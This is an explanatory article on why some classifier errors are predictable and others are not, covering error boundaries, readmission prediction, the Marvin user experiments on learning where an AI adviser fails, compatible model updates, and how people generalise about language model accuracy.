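# Why some classifier errors can be predicted and others cannot

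## Classifiers, decision boundaries and error boundaries

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those not. Nearly all classifiers make mistakes, but some mistakes are easier to predict than others. The line between the inputs a classifier gets right and the inputs it gets wrong is its error boundary. The boundary is deterministic when the errors fall in recognisable groups of cases, so that a person who knows the groups knows when to distrust the output, and stochastic when the classifier fails on some cases and succeeds on others that look the same.

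The difference matters most when a person gets advice from a classifier but makes the final decision, as doctors, judges and lenders now often do. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied the difference in that setting and suggested three reasons why an error boundary might be stochastic.

### A classifier that predicts readmission

Their main example is a classifier that advises a doctor on whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge. US incentive programmes tie hospitals' Medicare payments to readmission rates. Follow-up visits and phone calls can keep some patients from coming back, but few hospitals can afford to offer them to everyone. In *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure*, Bayati, Braverman and colleagues (2014) built such a classifier to choose which patients should get them, using records from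 a large hospital serving the Washington DC area.

A feature is a property of an input that a model or a person can use to tell it from other inputs. For a hospital visit, the features include the patient's age, laboratory results, medicines and recent trips to the emergency room. Bayati and colleagues encoded each visit as 3,388 yes-or-no features, of which their method kept 253. The label is the true answer, here whether the patient returned within 30 days. A learning algorithm takes a training set, a collection of past cases with their labels, and outputs a classifier. The training set in this study held 793 visits. The researchers kept another 379 visits, from a later period, as a test set that they did not use to build the model. They needed the test set because an algorithm can fit its training cases closely, including chance patterns, and still do badly on new patients.

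The error rate is the share of test cases on which the classifier's output differs from the label. In his university lecture notes, *Machine Learning*, Cesa-Bianchi (2026) calculates it by scoring each right answer 0 and each wrong answer 1, then averaging the scores over the test set. Accuracy is the share of test cases the classifier gets right. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model with 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, which has an accuracy of 80 percent and therefore an error rate of 20 percent.

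Many classifiers first compute a probability and then compare it with a threshold. Bayati and colleagues derived their threshold from costs. Let p be a patient's probability of returning and C the average cost of a readmission, so that doing nothing has an expected cost of pC. A follow-up programme that costs c and prevents a fraction e of readmissions changes the expected cost to c + p(1 − e)C. The programme pays for itself when p is greater than c/(eC). With their figures of 13,679 dollars for a readmission, 1,300 dollars for the programme and a 35 percent reduction, the threshold is about 27 percent. Only patients above it get the programme. The decision boundary separates inputs that the classifier puts in different classes, so here it lies where a patient's probability equals the threshold. If the programme cost 1,800 dollars, the boundary would move to about 38 percent, even though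 the patients and their estimated probabilities stayed the same.

These models are not very good, so a doctor who uses one to predict readmission will often get a wrong prediction. Researchers usually grade them by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to one who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 2014 classifier reached 0.66 on its test set. In *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, Al Wahaibi, Al Jaadi and colleagues (2026) tried six algorithms on 881 patients. The best reached 0.645 for readmission, though over 90 days and in a different population. Largely the same records gave 0.82 for death within 90 days, but that figure is uncertain because only 42 patients died.

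### Accept or override

Bansal and colleagues describe the work as a cycle. A patient arrives with features x, and the classifier recommends an action h(x), such as enrolling the patient in the programme. The doctor accepts the recommendation or overrides it. She then receives a reward that depends on what she did, what the best action would have been, and penalties for things such as the time she spent. Over many rounds, she learns from the rewards when to trust the classifier. This is harder to learn in a real hospital, because if a patient gets the programme and stays well, nobody can tell whether he needed it.

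She can err by accepting a bad recommendation or by overriding a good one. To avoid both errors, she needs an idea of where the classifier fails. Bansal and colleagues write this idea, her mental model, as a function m that takes the features she can see and returns true where she trusts the classifier and false where she does not. She is the observer here, meaning the person or program trying to predict where the classifier will err from a stated set of features. Her features may differ from the classifier's.

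### The error boundary

What her mental model ought to match is the error boundary. For a classifier h, Bansal and colleagues define it as a function

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

which takes an input and the classifier's output for that input, and returns true if the output is the correct action and false if it is not. (When they write a particular boundary as a formula, such as "young and low blood pressure", the formula picks out the cases where the classifier is *wrong*, so the two notations run in opposite directions.) They warn against confusing the error boundary with the decision boundary, and a chart with two features is enough to see why.

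On a chart with age on the horizontal axis and systolic blood pressure on the vertical axis, each patient is a dot. Suppose that patients return to hospital if they are over 70 or if their pressure is below 100. The true boundary between those who return and those who stay home runs down the chart at age 70 to a pressure of 100, then left to the edge. If the classifier has learnt only the age rule, its decision boundary is a vertical line at 70, from the top of the chart to the bottom.

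The two lines differ only in the lower left corner, among patients under 70 with pressure below 100. The classifier predicts that these patients will stay home, but all of them return. It is right about all other patients. The errors are the inputs between the decision boundary and the true boundary, and the error boundary is the outline of that region. The right side of the outline is part of the decision boundary, and the top is part of the true boundary.

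Higher up the chart, crossing the line at age 70 changes both the prediction and the truth, so the classifier is right on both sides and there is no error boundary. At age 40, a drop in pressure from 101 to 99 changes the truth but not the prediction, so there is an error boundary thirty years of age away from the decision boundary. A 30-year-old with very low blood pressure is in the region where a model based on age would be most confident, but the model is wrong about her. So a doctor who knows exactly how the classifier decides also needs to know something about the truth to tell where it fails.

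The chart is drawn as if age and blood pressure determine who returns. Real features seldom fully determine the outcome. Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of weather readings, where the same temperature, pressure and humidity come before rain on some days and sun on others. The definition of f also requires x to determine which action is correct, because f takes only x and h(x) and must give a single answer. If two patients have identical records and the same recommendation, but only one returns, f would have to be both true and false. In such cases, one can give only a probability of error.

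### Equal accuracy, different errors

A classifier's accuracy depends on how many errors it makes, not on which cases it gets wrong. There are more than ten billion ways to choose which ten of fifty patients are misclassified. With two classes, each choice gives a different set of predictions, and all of them are exactly 80 percent accurate.

Two equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who has to accept or override each recommendation. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. Classifier A is wrong about all 100 young patients with low blood pressure and no one else. Classifier B is wrong about one patient in ten in every group the doctor can distinguish. Suppose also that the doctor gets every case she studies right. With A, she can study the 100 young patients with low blood pressure, accept the other 900 recommendations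 and make no mistakes. With B, studying 100 cases catches about ten errors and misses about ninety. To catch them all, she would have to study all 1,000 patients, so the classifier would save her no work. This example is extreme, but in user experiments by Bansal and colleagues, systems with exactly the same accuracy led to different results for the human and machine together.

Errors that users have learnt to predict can still cause trouble if an update changes where they occur. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper from the same group, describes a hypothetical doctor who has used a readmission classifier for a year. It is 95 percent accurate, and she has learnt that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98 percent accurate but errs on elderly patients. The new classifier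 makes fewer errors overall, but the doctor will accept some of its errors on elderly patients because she has no reason to suspect them.

To see how much errors change in practice, the same researchers trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, then measured how often the second was right on cases the first had got right. They did this for repeat offending, credit risk and death in hospital, with two types of model, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The second classifier always had the better AUC, but it was right on between 40 and 76 percent of the cases the first had got right. The lowest figure was for a logistic regression that predicted death in hospital.

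At the lowest figure, the second classifier kept only 40 percent of the first one's correct answers. If it was still at least as accurate overall, the first was correct on at most about five in eight cases. The second may instead have made more errors in total despite its higher AUC, because AUC measures how well a classifier ranks patients, not how accurate its yes-or-no outputs are. Either way, the higher AUC did not guarantee that the second classifier would be correct where the first had been.

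Those pairs differ in quality as well as in their errors. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) instead compares medical models whose performance is statistically indistinguishable, and finds that their predictions for the same patient vary, for some patients more than for others. With two classes, two classifiers disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so two that are each 90 percent accurate can disagree on at most 20 percent of cases, and may disagree on far fewer. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines models that predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and finds that similarly accurate ones can agree on individuals substantially more often than the worst-case theory guarantees. Equally accurate models can therefore have different error boundaries, but how much those boundaries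 differ in practice varies with the task.

### Three suggested causes

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a classifier's errors might be scattered among its successes, as classifier B's are. Each reason raises a question that theory and experiment can address.

One possible reason that errors look unpredictable is generalisation. To avoid overfitting its training set, a learning algorithm may produce a simpler model that misclassifies some cases near the decision boundary, and it is an open question whether those cases resemble the ones the model classifies correctly. Another is representation mismatch, in which the classifier and the observer rely on different features, so that patients who differ for the model look the same to the doctor. It is unclear how much of the apparent disorder would disappear if the doctor could see more features. The last is randomness in the outcome,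 which would set a minimum error rate for any classifier using the given features, though that minimum is hard to estimate for a task like predicting readmission.

Bansal and colleagues attribute this last cause to missing features and an imperfect grasp of how features interact. Neither is the same as chance, because someone might later record the missing feature, and a better model might capture the interaction. Their definition also treats h as a fixed function that always gives the same recommendation for the same patient, but not all classifiers do this.

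## What makes an error boundary deterministic or stochastic

A classifier that errs on all young patients with low blood pressure, and on no one else, has a deterministic error boundary, which Bansal and colleagues call "non-stochastic". They compare it with a classifier that gets 10 percent of these patients right. A doctor who knows the second classifier very well may still be unable to tell which patients it will get right.

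The general definition needs two quantities. Let E be 1 when the classifier errs on a case and 0 when it is right, and let Z stand for everything the observer can see about the case. For each possible value z of Z, write

p(z) = P(E = 1 | Z = z)

for the share of errors among the cases that look like z to the observer. The boundary is deterministic for that observer if p(z) is 0 or 1 for every z that occurs. Otherwise it is stochastic.

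An observer who knows p can best predict whether the classifier is wrong on each case by guessing "wrong" where p is above one half and "right" everywhere else. Among cases that look like z, this guess fails with probability min(p, 1 − p), so her overall failure rate is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all cases. That average is zero exactly when the boundary is deterministic. It cannot exceed the classifier's error rate, because she could always guess "right" and fail only where the classifier fails. Classifiers A and B are each wrong about 100 patients in 1,000. The observer's failure rate is 0 for A and 10 percent for B, the lowest and highest possible at that error rate.

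This average can hide differences that matter to a doctor. Suppose a classifier errs on 18 percent of one half of her patients and 2 percent of the other half. Because p is below one half in both groups, her best guess is always that the classifier is right. That guess fails in 10 percent of cases, the same as if the errors were evenly spread. But if she has time to check 500 of 1,000 patients, she can catch 90 of the 100 errors by checking the riskier half, whereas with evenly spread errors she would catch about 50.

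### What the observer can see

The same errors can be deterministic for one observer and stochastic for another. The classifier in the earlier example has learnt only that patients over 70 return to hospital, but patients with a blood pressure below 100 also return. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are under 70, and 60 of these have low pressure. A doctor who sees age and pressure can identify all 60 errors. A clerk who sees only age knows that the classifier is right about the 400 older patients and wrong about one in ten of the younger ones, but he cannot tell which. His best guess is that the classifier is right about every patient, which misses all 60 errors.

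More features cannot make an observer's best guess worse, because she can ignore them. But a single extra feature can make unpredictable errors fully predictable. Suppose that a classifier errs exactly when an odd number of ten yes-or-no features are "yes", and that each feature is independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Someone who sees all ten features can predict every error. For someone who sees only nine, the probability of an error is one half in every case, so those nine features don't help her predict errors at all.

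*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) compares programs that estimate a model's loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction turned out to be. It ranks them by the information they receive. The weakest programs receive only the model's prediction, and stronger ones also receive the input features. The strongest also receive another representation of the case, which may come from inside the model, such as the last layers of a neural network, or from outside it, such as an expert's observations. In one example, a hospital uses a model that screens X-rays. Its doctors' notes and the patients' medical histories, which the model's developers never had, may help the hospital predict the model's mistakes.

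A program with enough computing power could work out the inside representation by running the model on the input, but no amount of computing will recover the other kind if the input lacks the necessary information, as when an X-ray does not contain the patient's medical history. Observers can therefore differ in computing power as well as in information, and the definition above accounts only for information.

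### One-sided and two-sided boundaries

Few people could keep track of p for every combination of features. Bansal and colleagues describe a boundary more simply, with a formula f for the cases where errors are likely and a pair of probabilities:

(P(err | not f), P(err | f))

The first number is the error rate where the formula does not hold, and the second is the error rate where it does. If f is "young and low blood pressure", the deterministic classifier has the pair (0, 1), and the one that gets 10 percent of this group right has (0, 0.9). In their user experiments, Bansal and colleagues also tried (0, 0.85) and (0, 0.7). They call these boundaries one-sided, because errors occur only where the formula holds. A boundary of (0.15, 0.85) is two-sided, because errors also occur where the formula does not hold.

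The two types are very different for a doctor who relies on the formula. Suppose 100 of her 1,000 patients satisfy it. With (0, 0.85), all 85 errors are in that group, so she can safely accept the other 900 recommendations, and she loses only the time she spends on the 15 patients the classifier got right. With (0.15, 0.85), the group still has 85 errors, but there are another 135 among the 900 patients she thought fairly safe. She can now catch all the errors only by checking everyone.

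The pair of numbers depends on the formula as well as the classifier. For the classifier that knows only the age rule, the clerk's formula "under 70" gives (0, 0.1), while the doctor's formula "under 70 with pressure below 100" gives (0, 1). A result of (0, 0.9) therefore does not prove that the last 10 percent is unpredictable. The young patients whom the classifier got right may all have been taking the same medicine, which the formula does not include.

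### Parsimony and accuracy

A boundary is parsimonious if its description is short. Bansal and colleagues measure this by writing the formula as a list of alternatives, then counting the alternatives and the conditions in each. "Old with high blood pressure, or young with low blood pressure" has two alternatives with two conditions each, so it is less parsimonious than "young with low blood pressure". The longer formula still describes a deterministic boundary if the classifier errs on all of those patients and no others. A formula that holds 90 percent of the time can be as short as one that always holds, but it describes a stochastic boundary.

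The length of a description also depends on the notation. The rule about an odd number of "yes" features takes one sentence in English, but writing it as a list of alternatives takes 512 entries, each with ten conditions.

Bansal and colleagues do not fully separate a boundary's simplicity from its determinism. In their introduction, they describe a non-stochastic boundary as one where a small set of features cleanly separates mistakes from correct predictions. Their formal definition requires the boundary to separate all mistakes from correct predictions but sets no limit on the number of features, so a boundary that takes forty features to describe might meet only the formal definition. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, a dissertation that includes the same work, lists the properties separately, saying that users form a mental model more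 easily when the boundary is "simple and deterministic". A developer may have to trade one for the other, because making a boundary more parsimonious might also make it more stochastic, as the 2019 paper notes.

A classifier's accuracy does not determine whether its error boundary is deterministic. A classifier that misclassifies 40 percent of patients has a deterministic boundary if those are exactly the patients over 70, while one that misclassifies 1 percent has a stochastic boundary if the doctor cannot tell those patients from the rest. Even a classifier that is always wrong has a deterministic boundary, and if there are only two classes, a doctor who knows to reverse every recommendation will find it as useful as a perfect one.

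### Calibration

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each prediction. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level t, a share t of its predictions at that level are right. A model that gives every prediction a confidence of 90 percent, and is right 90 percent of the time, meets this definition. Its scores don't help identify the errors, because they are all the same. Another model might give a score of 60 percent to every right answer and 55 percent to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, since the scores should be 100 and 0 percent, but they separate every error from every right answer.

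Rabanser and Papernot study selective classifiers, which withhold a prediction when the score is low. They compare each one with an ideal that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a classifier is 80 percent accurate, a user with the ideal ranking can accept the top 80 percent of its predictions without accepting any errors. If the ranking is random, about a fifth of the accepted predictions will be wrong. Scores can match the ideal only if they completely separate the errors from the right answers, so that the error boundary is deterministic for someone who sees the scores.

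Recalibration often changes the scores without changing how they rank the cases. Rabanser and Papernot tested a common method, temperature scaling, on three networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant and can alter the ranking slightly. It improved calibration in all three networks, but the shortfall from the ideal ranking hardly changed. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which reorders the cases, reduced the shortfall most.

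Calibration within groups of similar cases is more closely related to predicting errors. Gollakota and colleagues prove that if a program can estimate a model's loss better than the model's own confidence does, the model must be miscalibrated on some group that the program can identify. The reverse also holds, except where the model's predictions are near 50 percent, because the loss is then almost the same whatever the outcome. But good calibration in every group does not make a boundary deterministic. If a model is 90 percent confident and 90 percent accurate in each group a doctor can recognise, she still will not know which tenth of its predictions in any group are wrong.

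### Systematic errors and deterministic programs

Errors are systematic when a common cause pushes many predictions in the same direction. A model that underestimates risk in the elderly might be wrong about 30 percent of elderly patients and 5 percent of the others. Those extra errors have a single cause, but the doctor cannot say which elderly patients they will affect, so the boundary is stochastic for her. Now suppose instead that a typist makes slips in twelve records and that the classifier errs on exactly those twelve. The slips were accidents, but for anyone who has a list of the twelve records the boundary is deterministic. (The statistician's split of error into bias and variance is a different matter, since it concerns the sources of error and not who can foresee it.)

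Philosophers distinguish a random process from a random product for similar reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives the example of a researcher who samples incomes by choosing everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7. Although the researcher uses a fixed rule, the sample can be random with respect to income because minute of birth is unrelated to income.

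A deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, can have a stochastic error boundary. Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that where two classes overlap, the true class can be random even though the classifier's output is fixed. With two classes, knowing whether that output is wrong reveals the true class. So if an observer has exactly the classifier's features, even her best predictions of its errors are wrong at the Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach with those features.

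An error can be predictable even when the output is not, but only if there are at least three classes. Suppose a program labels every photograph of a cat "dog" or "fox" at random and gets all other photographs right. Anyone who can recognise a cat can predict that the program will mislabel it, but not which of the two labels it will give.

### Errors that follow a hidden rule

The definition also needs to take computing power into account. Suppose a programmer starts with a two-class classifier that is always right, and makes it give the wrong answer whenever a pseudorandom generator produces a 1. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) explains that this is equivalent to saying no efficient program can predict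 the next digit noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist. The programmer can use the seed to predict every error, but a user without it can't efficiently predict them noticeably better than by guessing. It seems natural to call the boundary deterministic for the programmer and stochastic for the user.

The definition based on p gives a different answer if the user has kept records. Suppose the seed is 128 binary digits long and she knows on which of the first 1,000 cases the classifier erred. In principle, she could run the generator with each of the 2^128 possible seeds, and almost certainly only one would reproduce her records. Her records therefore determine where the next error will be, and p is 0 or 1. But even at a trillion seeds a second, the search would take hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

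*Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* makes the same point about the generator's output.

This 2009 paper explains that the output has a short description, the seed and the program, but that an observer with limited computing power would never discover it. Ordinary file compression, for example, would rarely shorten the string. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) quotes the maxim "Randomness is in the eye of the beholder" for such cases.

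Errors can look random even when no information is hidden from the observer. If a classifier always gives the same answer for the same photograph, and the photographs and their labels are fixed, then it is always right or always wrong about each one. But a person may look at two pictures of brown dogs on grass and see no reason why the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. She also doesn't know which such picture she will get next, so she can only assign a probability of error, p. This is the share of errors among such pictures in this collection, and it could be different in another. Calling a boundary deterministic therefore requires specifying the population of cases as well as the observer.

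If she saw the exact value of every pixel, she would have all the information the classifier has, but she could not work out its answer from a million numbers. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* similarly speculates that neurologists might find the activity of a deterministic network of simple artificial neurons as unpredictable as a normal brain recording.

### Any finite list of errors has a rule

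A more basic objection is that, if any rule is allowed, the definition can fail to distinguish deterministic boundaries from stochastic ones. Suppose a classifier errs on 100 of 1,000 test patients, and no two patients have identical records. A rule that lists the complete records of the 100 misclassified patients separates all the mistakes from all the correct predictions, however scattered the mistakes are. Such a rule exists for any set of mistakes on these patients, so every boundary on this test set would count as deterministic.

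Mathematicians met the same problem when they tried to define a random sequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence of 0s and 1s is random if no betting system can pick out places where 1s are more common than in the whole sequence. But some conceivable system always happens to pick exactly the places with 1s, so in 1940 Alonzo Church allowed only systems that a computer could carry out. Finzi and colleagues describe the same difficulty with statistical tests. If every test counts, every sequence fails, because for any sequence there is a test that rejects just that sequence.

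Church's restriction works for infinite sequences but not for a finite list of errors, because a computer program can contain the whole list. In the approach that Andrei Kolmogorov and others developed, a finite sequence is random if the shortest program that produces it is about as long as the sequence itself, and it has a pattern if that program is much shorter.

Likewise, it takes about 464 binary digits to specify which 100 of the 1,000 patients the classifier got wrong. If each record has 253 yes-or-no features, as in the readmission model of Bayati and colleagues, there are 127,512 possible rules with two conditions, and 17 binary digits are enough to specify one. If the errors were scattered at random, the chance that any of these rules matched them exactly would be practically nil. A short rule that does match is therefore good evidence of a real pattern, whereas the 100-alternative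 list could have been written whatever the errors were.

Limiting the length of the rule is not enough when there are few cases. With 20 patients, two errors and 253 features that behave like independent coin tosses, about 45 of the two-condition rules would match the errors by luck. The remedy is to choose a rule first and then test it on new cases. The list of patients fails this test because it contains no new patients and so misses every new error. The list of mistyped records is different because someone could compile it before the classifier made any predictions.

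Testing on new cases is not enough without a limit on the rule, because a defender of the list can add the new errors to it and claim that the longer rule was the true one all along. The limit must cover finding the rule as well as using it. In the pseudorandom generator example, a rule that contains the right seed is short and quick to run, but the user has no practical way to find it.

A better definition starts from the rules that an observer could reliably find and apply with the features, past cases, time and memory she has. The boundary is deterministic for her if one of these rules predicts every error in new cases from the same population. If none does, the error rate of the best rule measures how stochastic the boundary is for her. That rate is at least the average of min(p, 1 − p), which assumes an observer with no such limits.

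A drawback of this definition is that parsimony and determinism are no longer fully independent. A boundary that is too complicated for a doctor to learn is stochastic for her, even if a computer could predict every error. Bansal and colleagues suggest that users might cope with a somewhat more complex boundary if they had a scratchpad that recorded and summarised the errors they had seen.

In practice, no test can prove that a rule's error rate is exactly zero. If a rule makes no mistakes on 300 new patients, the data are still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an error rate of about 1 percent.

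## How well people learn where a classifier fails

A deterministic error boundary helps a doctor only if she knows where it lies, and she usually has to learn this from the cases she happens to see. Bansal and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Beyond Accuracy*, the paper that proposed the three causes of stochastic boundaries. They used a computer game in which nobody could be an expert, so a player's score depended on how well she learned where her adviser failed.

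### The Marvin experiments

The game takes place on an imaginary assembly line, where the player labels objects of different shapes, colours and sizes "defective" or "not defective". An AI adviser called Marvin recommends a label for each object. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button that always gives the right label. Accepting a correct recommendation earns her 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs her 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The software, an open-source platform called CAJA, generates the true labels at random, so she cannot learn to identify defective objects herself. With practice, she can learn which objects Marvin gets wrong, because Marvin's errors follow a formula such as "small circles".

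If p is the chance that Marvin is wrong about an object, accepting the recommendation earns an average of

4(1 − p) − 16p = 4 − 20p

cents. This is positive only when p is below 20 percent, so the player should accept below that level and compute above it. In a companion experiment, Marvin was right about 80 percent of all objects. At that accuracy, a player who always accepts earns nothing on average, and neither does one who always computes. To make any money, she has to learn where the errors are.

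The researchers tried four error boundaries. The second error rate in each pair applies where the formula holds. The table shows the average gain, in cents, from accepting in each case. The last column shows what a player who knew the formula could earn from 100 objects if Marvin were 80 percent accurate overall.

| Boundary | Accepting where the formula does not hold | Accepting where it holds | Best total for 100 objects |
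|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +4 | −16 | 320 |
| (0, 0.85) | +4 | −13 | 306 |
| (0, 0.7) | +4 | −10 | 286 |
| (0.15, 0.85) | +1 | −13 | 93 |

For all four boundaries, the best strategy is to compute where the formula holds and accept everywhere else. But with the two-sided boundary, in the last row, this strategy earns less than a third as much as with the others and is harder to discover. At 80 percent accuracy, about 70 percent of Marvin's errors would be on objects that the formula does not cover, so a player who looked for what the mistakes had in common would mostly be examining the wrong objects.

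Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. With the three one-sided boundaries, the share of players who made the best choice rose from round to round, and the trend reached 100 percent. With the two-sided boundary, the share stayed near 50 percent, about what players would have achieved by choosing between the two buttons at random.

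Players also had more trouble with the one-sided boundaries when the errors were less regular. With (0, 0.7), there were more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players trusted it. Some of those players may have been right not to trust it, because where the formula holds, Marvin is wrong 70 percent of the time and a player who accepts its recommendation loses 10 cents on average.

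One player learned in stages where Marvin fails. Marvin erred on all small circles, whatever their colour. After an early loss, she began to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. Several losses later she overrode it on those too, and then made another mistake on a red one. She treated all small circles alike only after that, and she made far fewer mistakes after about round 45. Her first rule was too narrow, but other players can make the opposite mistake and distrust all small shapes, which costs them the 4 cents they could have earned on each small square.

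Players also scored higher when Marvin's errors followed a formula with one alternative, such as "red and square", than when they followed one with two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". (Different players got different colours and shapes, in case some were easier to notice.) Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased, since players then had more possible formulas to consider.

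The effect of adding conditions to a single alternative is less clear. For a given number of features, *Beyond Accuracy* reports higher scores with more conditions, which it attributes to the errors becoming more specific. But in their workshop paper on updates, Bansal and colleagues summarise their results as showing that boundaries with fewer conditions are easier to learn.

### How far the game resembles real work

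These experiments were small. To remove careless workers, the researchers dropped those who scored in the bottom quarter, which would leave about 19 of every 25. But a low score can also come from trying to learn the boundary and failing, so dropping those people makes the workers look better at learning than they were.

The result for two-sided boundaries comes from a single condition, in which the players had less reason to learn. A cautious player who computed everything would have given up only about 1 cent on each object that the formula did not cover, compared with 4 cents with the one-sided boundaries. The experiment therefore can't separate the difficulty of seeing the pattern from the smaller reward for using it. Repeating it with payments adjusted so that knowing the formula was worth the same in every condition would help to separate the two.

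The game is easier than a doctor's work in that the player gets her result at once and the compute button is never wrong. A doctor may wait a month to learn whether a patient returned, and her own judgement is fallible. But players could learn where Marvin fails only by trial and error, which makes the game harder in another way. A doctor knows some medicine, so if a classifier ignores blood pressure, she might guess which patients it will get wrong before she has seen any errors.

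Another limit is that the experimenters chose the error boundaries. They gave Marvin a short formula to follow, and where they added randomness, they set its rate. The results show that people can learn a short, one-sided rule from feedback, but not that the errors of real classifiers follow such rules.

### Updates that move the errors

A user's knowledge of a classifier can mislead them after the developer replaces it, as with the doctor whose updated readmission model began to fail on elderly patients. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call an update compatible to the extent that it fits the user's experience with the old version. They used Marvin to test whether compatibility affects how well people perform.

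Their players labelled 150 objects. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first and 85 percent of the time after an update halfway through. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. For another, the update was compatible, so if Marvin had erred on blue squares, it might now err only on small blue squares. For the last group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

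An update that makes Marvin more accurate can still reduce a player's earnings. Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and that a player has learned to compute those and accept Marvin's recommendations on the rest. She earns 320 cents per 100 objects. After a compatible update, Marvin errs on only 15 of the blue squares. She still earns 320 cents if she doesn't notice the change, and 340 once she learns the new boundary. After an incompatible update, all 15 errors might be among the 80 objects on which she accepts Marvin's recommendations. She then earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, which is less than the 100 cents she would earn by ignoring what she had learned and accepting every recommendation.

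The experiment followed the same pattern. Players who got the compatible update did better than players who got no update, and players who got the incompatible one did worse because they had to relearn the boundary. Their scores steadied once they had relearned it. The harm from an incompatible update therefore depends partly on how many cases a user sees before the next update. A doctor who sees a few relevant patients a month may never see enough of them to learn the new boundary.

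Bansal and colleagues define two kinds of compatibility. An update is locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new classifier is right in every case where she trusted the old one and the old one was right. It is globally compatible if the new classifier is right wherever the old one was, which protects every user, whatever her mental model. Few real updates are globally compatible, and their own classifiers for repeat offending, credit risk and hospital deaths fell well short of that standard.

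Ordinary training has no reason to preserve the old classifier's correct answers, since it compares the new one only with the true labels. The researchers therefore added a penalty for new errors. If L is the usual loss on a case, they minimise

L + λD,

where D equals L if the old classifier was right about the case and 0 if it was wrong. In effect, cases that the old classifier got right count 1 + λ times, and all others count once. A larger λ makes the update more compatible but leaves the new classifier less free to improve elsewhere. In tests on the same three tasks, the developers could gain a fair amount of compatibility at little cost in performance, but pushing it further cost more and more. The group also tried penalising any departure from the old classifier's probabilities, which has the drawback of teaching the new classifier the old one's mistakes.

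Different users rely on a classifier for different cases, so they need it to avoid different errors. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adapted the penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20 percent on average, and by up to 300 percent for some users. The method requires the developer to know something about each user's past cases and to maintain different versions of the model, which may be impractical for a product with many users.

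### Generalising from one answer to the next

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can respond to almost any question. On a multiple-choice test it acts as a classifier, because it picks one of a fixed set of answers. Marvin's players saw the same few kinds of object repeatedly, but people who use a language model seldom ask the same question twice, so they must judge from its answers to some questions whether to trust it on others.

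In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked paid respondents how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed the respondents how the model had answered another question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

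For most pairs chosen at random, people did not change their estimate at all. To find pairs that did make a difference, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which ones would. BERT reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People's generalisations therefore follow patterns that a program can learn. One pattern is that people change their estimates more often after a wrong answer, where BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46 percent, than after a right one, where it averaged 32 percent.

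These habits can mislead people about a model whose abilities are uneven. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic, where it makes no mistakes. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics, including single-variable calculus, which it always gets wrong. The second user can therefore get more wrong answers, even though the second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

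Real models of the time had similar gaps. The researchers found cases where Llama-2, a model from Meta, answered one question correctly, which made people more confident that it would get another right, but it got that one wrong. In one pair, it calculated an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it tracked which football players had swapped positions with each other but failed on an almost identical puzzle. A user who sorted questions by subject, or even by wording, could not have predicted the error in the football pair.

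Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight models, and scored the match for users with different tolerances for error. A user who trusts a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong has a threshold of 50 percent, and Marvin's payments imply a threshold of 80 percent. GPT-4 had the best score at thresholds of 50 percent (0.569) and 90 percent. At 99 percent it had the worst score (0.379), and the small model Alpaca had the best (0.392). People expected too much of the stronger model, and this mattered most for users with the least tolerance for error.

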